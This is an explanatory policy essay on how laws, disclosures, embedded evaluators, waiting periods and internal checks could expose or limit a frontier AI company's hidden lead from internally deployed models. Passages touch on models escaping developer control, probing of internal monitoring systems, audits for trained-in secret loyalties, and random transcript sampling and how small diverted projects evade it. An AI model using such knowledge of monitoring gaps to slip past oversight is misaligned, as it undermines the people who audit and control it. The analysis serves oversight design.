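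### What developers already have to report

California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, places its main duties on companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 calculations and earn more than $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies much of it. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compares the January 2026 versions of both laws with the European rules and a federal bill on how each treats a model that never leaves the company.

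California and New York both cover models used internally to some extent. A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review those risks before it releases a model or uses one "extensively internally", and send the state a confidential summary of its assessments every quarter. It must also report serious safety incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

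Neither law defines "extensively", so a company could describe months of heavy use as testing. The company also decides when it has changed a model enough to need a new disclosure. Kwon and Casper imagine a system that a company assesses in January, then retrains and connects to new tools throughout February. By March it may be far more capable, though no single change was large enough to require a new disclosure. The state then gets a summary without the underlying test results and has no independent way to check it. New York at least makes large developers register, so officials know whom to ask, while California has no register.

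The definition of a catastrophe matters even more for exposing a hidden lead. California's definition covers only incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and only by certain routes, such as help with biological weapons or a model escaping its developer's control. A company could have a model a year ahead of anything on sale and comply fully with the state's law without disclosing how far ahead it was. An executive who used that model to outmanoeuvre regulators wouldn't be creating a catastrophic risk under this definition.

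The European Union's rules cover more, at least as written. Its AI Act applies when a company puts a system into service for its "own use", but exempts systems built purely for scientific research. Kwon and Casper think that using a model to speed up commercial AI development doesn't qualify for the exemption, and that most working internal models would fall under the Act. But the Act's limits are untested, and an American company may be able to avoid it by restricting a new model to its American staff.

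Developers can sign the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those who sign agree to assess risks throughout a model's life and report serious incidents, even if the model never goes on sale. They have to submit a detailed report on what the model can do only when they put the model on the market. Until then, officials mostly see a general description of the company's procedures.

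The federal bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and weights. No other measure in the comparison gives officials this much access, but they would have to know that a model existed before asking for it. The bill also defines deployment as letting a system out of the developer's custody, so its ban on unapproved deployment wouldn't apply to a model that stays in-house. A company could ignore its duty to cooperate for years, and officials would probably find out only if an employee told them.

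### What a more useful report would contain

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) lists questions whose answers would give officials much more information. Several bear directly on the size of a lead: how internal models differ in ability from public ones, how they score on tests of AI research, and what share of the company's internal AI computing they use. Others concern what work the models do, how long they run without human direction, and what proportion of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. The rest cover safeguards, tests of those safeguards, forbidden uses, and who has access.

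Companies would object to answering everything, so the list has four priorities:

1. Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor, and how will it respond to them?
2. How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of public models?
3. What safeguards are in place?
4. What proportion of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The second question would expose a hidden lead better than anything in current law. But the shortlist omits the question of who has access, although Charnock and colleagues say elsewhere that the answer would help outsiders judge how concentrated control is. From the shortlisted questions alone, a government could learn that an unreleased model was far better at hacking than anything on sale, but not that only five people could use it.

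The proposal calls for a new report whenever a company's internal use changes significantly, and at least every 90 days. The first requirement matters more. If a company reported only once a quarter and began using a new model the day after filing, officials might not learn of it until three months into a four-month lead. But the company would decide which changes are significant.

Stix and colleagues had made related proposals in work for Apollo Research, a safety organisation in London. They wanted companies to write down which staff may use an internal model and for what purposes, to give an oversight board authority over internal deployment, and to share critical details confidentially with selected government bodies. Confidentiality matters because news that a company had moved half its chips to internal research might frighten its rivals into doing the same. Charnock and colleagues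 propose publishing rounded figures and sending the details to regulators or auditors.

A dishonest report would be hard to detect. Charnock and colleagues accept this, but think companies have little reason to mislead, because a false statement stays on record and can be used against them later. That argument is reasonable for a company that cuts corners, but much less reassuring for a chief executive who expects to be beyond anyone's reach by the time the lie is discovered. Mowshowitz objects that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy SB 53 and uses another "for real". He doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that Meta or xAI would find hard to game.

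### Inspectors with a desk

METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has been gaining better access to the evidence. Its 2025 pilot review drew on internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied on more sensitive material, including the company's own monitoring for signs that its research was accelerating. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic shared some of this unpublished evidence with the reviewers.

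In October 2026 Anthropic went further and let six METR employees work as embedded evaluators. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that they have company computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction without revealing the redacted material. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that the six can't share what they learn even with METR colleagues who work with Anthropic on other projects.

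Other evaluators get less. SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval.

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes an arrangement meant to close the gap between what a company and its evaluators understand about the company's systems. This arrangement could work well for exposing a hidden lead. Six people with employee-like access would hear about a much stronger model soon after the staff did, and the public might hear about it in METR's next report, subject to redactions.

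It would work less well against a secret project run by the company's leaders. The evaluators see roughly what the risk assessment teams see, and a chief executive would hide a secret project from those teams first. To find one, evaluators would need access to records of who uses the company's chips and the right to ask about any large job they couldn't identify.

Anthropic compares its evaluators to the examiners regulators place inside big banks, but admits the parallel is imperfect. Banks can't choose or dismiss their examiners, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own evaluators. Reuters reported that both companies had sought considerable control over what reviewers could publish, though CNA quotes a source who says Anthropic later became more open. Mowshowitz praises both companies for promising employee-like access, but thinks neither has fully delivered it, because they have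 intellectual property to protect and real openness is expensive and annoying.

Even limited access has been useful. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. They also report that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their strongest in-house models for a single assessment of the risks of internal use at all four companies. Regular assessments like this could let outsiders compare unreleased models across companies, which they cannot do now.

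Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier company to have embedded evaluators. His plan would also require tests by government agencies or licensed outsiders, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Licensing would help keep evaluators independent, since a public body would decide who was fit to do the work. It would help more if that body also assigned and paid them.

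Employees can reveal things that evaluators never see. SB 53 makes large developers set up an anonymous channel for concerns and give monthly updates on their response. But its special protections apply to staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so they may not cover an infrastructure engineer who notices a strange job running on 300 chips. Other California law protects any employee who reports a crime, but it isn't a crime to keep a powerful model secret or to let only the chief executive use it. RAISE had no whistleblower protections of its own when Kwon and Casper examined it. Extending protection to all staff, and to reports about who has access to a model, would be among the easiest improvements to make.

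### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page list of voluntary promises. Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and appoint an independent board committee to oversee all this.

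The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord at length. The accord covers models "during training and deployment", so it includes models a company never sells. But the risks it names are cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems. A company can keep every promise in the accord without revealing that a model exists or recording how its own executives use it.

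Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but didn't sign. The companies have no common auditor or test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, though they agreed to meet regularly and develop standards. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" that is to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. Trump announced the force on 4 October, so the report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

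The board committee is the accord's most promising way to control a company's leaders, because it could receive warnings that a chief executive would rather hide. Its independence depends on who can replace the directors. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a committee there probably couldn't stop him, though it could embarrass him.

Amodei welcomed the accord but doesn't think voluntary promises are enough. According to InfoCom, he argues that a single company breaking its promises could put the public at risk.

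### Making a new model wait

Reports and inspections tell outsiders about a lead but don't limit what the leader does with it, as a waiting period would. Amodei proposes barring developers, for the first 60 to 90 days, from using a significantly more capable model to improve future frontier models. A qualified agency could make the period much longer. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version on itself and may extend it, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

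Fourteen days is fairly long by industry standards. Before staff began using Mythos Preview widely, Anthropic allowed 24 hours to stress-test the model's alignment, meaning whether it behaved as its developers intended.

Patel's amendment would require 90 days of public use first. A simple example shows how the rules differ. Suppose a company finishes a model on 1 January 2027. With its older model, it would need 240 days of research to produce a successor, and the new model would double the pace. If the company has to wait w days, it does that much of the work at the old speed and the rest at twice the speed, so the successor takes

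w + (240 − w)/2 = 120 + w/2 days

Suppose also that the company needs 60 days to build safeguards before it can sell the model.

| Rule | Public gets the model | New model joins AI research | Successor is ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | When the company chooses, or never | 1 January | 1 May |
| Anthropic's 14 days | When the company chooses, or never | 15 January | 8 May |
| 60 days | When the company chooses, or never | 2 March | 31 May |
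| 90 days | When the company chooses, or never | 1 April | 15 June |
| 90 days of public use | 2 March | 31 May | 15 July |

If the new model doubles the pace of research, each day of waiting delays the successor by half a day, because the company can keep working with the old model. If the new model raised the pace by only 20%, each day of waiting would delay the successor by a sixth of a day, and a 90-day wait by about two weeks. The rule has the greatest effect when a new model accelerates research the most. Doubling is a generous assumption. The Straits Times reports a METR finding that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, but that compares having AI with not having it, and the gain from one model to the next is presumably smaller.

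Lifland has a more detailed model that follows several generations. He estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. These are middle estimates from very wide ranges, and they assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every improvement. A 14-day wait would cause delays of about two weeks and four weeks, respectively. By the same method, Anthropic's decision to postpone a training run by six weeks causes a delay of only two or three days, because the company can keep doing research in the meantime. He thinks this last estimate is slightly too low.

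If every developer has to wait equally long, a follower four months behind stays roughly four months behind, but the gap in capability would be smaller than without the rule because everyone would be moving more slowly. If only one company waits, it loses time with each generation. In the 14-day example it loses a week, which is a small enough delay for Anthropic to accept alone. A 90-day wait would set it back six weeks each generation and would be hard to sustain unless rivals had to wait too.

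### What a waiting period would miss

A ban on using a model for AI research still allows every other use. Under the 60-to-90-day rule, executives could use a new model on the day its training ended to plan a lobbying campaign or look for flaws in a rival's network. The rule targets recursive self-improvement, and it slows the growth of a lead without exposing it or sharing it with anyone.

Patel's amendment does more here than a 14-day rule, because outsiders would know what the model could do and have three months to use it themselves before it helped build anything stronger. This difference already matters in practice. The Straits Times reports that Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. Under a 14-day rule, the company could still use such a model to help build the next one after two weeks, which Patel's amendment would forbid.

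But he would let the public version refuse to do frontier AI research, so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to catch up during the wait. Domestic rivals couldn't either, and on day 91 the developer would again be the only one with access to the ability that does most to extend a lead. Letting vetted outside laboratories use the full model at the same time as the developer would fix this, but the model could then leak from more places.

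A determined company could also exploit gaps in both versions. It could release ten small improvements in-house, none of them "significantly" more capable than the last. It could use a nearly finished model for research before the waiting period began, or declare training finished and keep improving the model during the waiting period. Under Patel's rule, a company could put the model on sale at a price hardly anyone would pay. It also isn't always clear what counts as research on future models. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum, with AI that writes routine data-filtering code at one end and AI that builds its successor unaided at the other. Someone with access to the company's records would have to decide where each job fell, so a waiting period probably won't work without embedded evaluators.

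Lifland supports the idea but wants a longer wait. He would rather pause AI research and development as soon as possible and negotiate a slowdown with China. Failing that, he sees more promise in capping the computing power that companies may use for AI research. A cap would be easier to check than a rule about which models companies use for which jobs, since chips are physical and draw a lot of power. Inspectors would still have to tell research from other computing.

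Amodei prefers to tie the pace of AI development to safety. Under his plan, the government could block a model's training or use, even inside the company, if the model's abilities passed certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety and security. This would cover internal use, which the June 2026 export order did not restrict. He wants a defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable while the science of risk assessment is so immature, but he would still give the government this power because the alternative is to trust the companies.

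The power to block is the best available answer to Mowshowitz's complaint that tests and audits lack enforcement. Without it, an evaluator who finds something alarming can only publish the finding and hope that someone acts on it. But a president might be tempted to use the power to punish one company and favour another, so it matters a great deal whether a court can quickly review a decision to block.

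None of these American rules would bind a Chinese developer. According to InfoCom, Amodei's plan therefore includes tighter export controls, such as a ban on shipping chips and chipmaking equipment to China and an end to remote Chinese access to data centres. If these controls worked, American companies could wait longer without falling behind.

### Checks on the people in charge

The last group of measures deals with a company's own leaders. Forethought's study of AI-enabled coups recommended several, including shared authority over sensitive uses, monitoring of internal use, audits for secret loyalties, and wider sharing of the most dangerous abilities. Companies could adopt most of these without waiting for a law, but a leader who can introduce such rules can usually suspend them.

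American missile officers work in pairs so that neither can launch alone. An AI company could similarly require several people to approve any request to remove a model's safeguards, retrain it privately or assign hundreds of agents to a confidential project. But the president can order a nuclear launch without anyone's agreement, and a company's approval rule has the same weakness if it doesn't apply to the chief executive. At least one approver should be someone the chief executive can't dismiss, such as a member of an independent board committee, and the computers should block the request until that person has signed.

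Logs of internal use would make misuse harder to hide. Anthropic's staff read only about 50 flagged transcripts a week, and whoever controls the monitors can influence which ones. An outside auditor could instead pick transcripts at random. If a hidden project produces a fraction f of all transcripts and the auditor reads N of them, the chance of seeing at least one from the project is

1 − (1 − f)^N

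Suppose an executive diverts 300 of 30,000 agents, or 1%. An auditor who reads 50 random transcripts a week has about a 40% chance of seeing one from the project in the first week and a 98% chance within eight weeks. If only three agents are diverted, the chance within eight weeks is about 4%. Random checks can therefore catch a large project with little reading, but they will probably miss a small one. The auditor also has to recognise what the transcript shows, and the log has to be complete. A separate record of chip use would help reveal gaps in the log, because agents missing from it still use chips.

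Audits for secret loyalties need even deeper access. In Lamerton and Roger's experiments, talking with the model almost never exposed a narrow loyalty, while checking the training data worked much better. A useful audit would therefore include the data and the weights. METR's current terms exclude the model's design, though according to Clubic, Anthropic generally tries to share it when there is a strong enough reason. A plotter could show the auditor a clean set of data and train on another. To prevent this, the company could give an outsider a cryptographic hash of the data before training began, and the auditor could later check that the files matched it and repeat part of the training. Armies and ministries can refuse to buy any system that hasn't passed such an audit, without waiting for legislation.

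Sharing a capability with several independent bodies ends the developer's exclusive access to it. If a legislature's technical staff, a safety institute, a few universities and some critical infrastructure companies can all use a model at full strength as soon as the developer's executives can, nobody gets a private advantage in hacking or political strategy. The bodies have to be independent of one another, so five agencies that answer to the same president count as one. They also need enough chips to run the model on a large scale.

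Sharing the weights with more recipients increases the risk of a leak, so in most cases the developer should offer access on its own servers instead. But the developer could then withdraw that access when it mattered most, unless a contract or law prevented it.

The table matches each remedy to the kind of secret or control it addresses.

| Remedy | Status and who must comply | Secret or control it addresses | Easiest way round it |
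|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly summaries to the state | Law in California, and in New York from January 2027; large developers | How a company uses a model, but only as far as catastrophic risk | Call the use testing, or write a vague summary |
| EU code of practice | In force; companies that sign it | Some risks of internal use, and serious incidents | Keep the model off the market or outside the EU |
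| Reports on internal models every 90 days | Proposed by Charnock and colleagues; frontier developers | That a capability exists, and how the company uses it | Understate the model's ability |
| Embedded evaluators | Voluntary, begun at Anthropic | Existence and use, and some secrets of method | Keep a project from the risk teams |
| Whistleblower protection | Law in California; covers staff who handle safety risks | Any secret that an employee notices | Tell very few people |
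| White House Accord | Voluntary; six companies | Weak checks on safety, and on leaders through the board | Choose a friendly auditor, or withdraw |
| Waiting period | 14 days at Anthropic; 60 to 90 days proposed for all | Use of a new model to extend a lead | Make many small improvements, or relabel the research |
| 90 days of public use first | Proposed by Patel; all frontier developers | Existence, and control over who has access | Sell the model at a prohibitive price |
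| Approval by several people, with logs | Proposed; company leaders and staff | Control over access and sensitive uses | Appoint loyal approvers, or use unlogged chips |
| Audits for secret loyalties | Proposed; developers and their military or government suppliers | Control over training | Show the auditor different data |
| Sharing with independent bodies | Proposed; the leading developer | Exclusive access | Share a weaker version, or too little compute |
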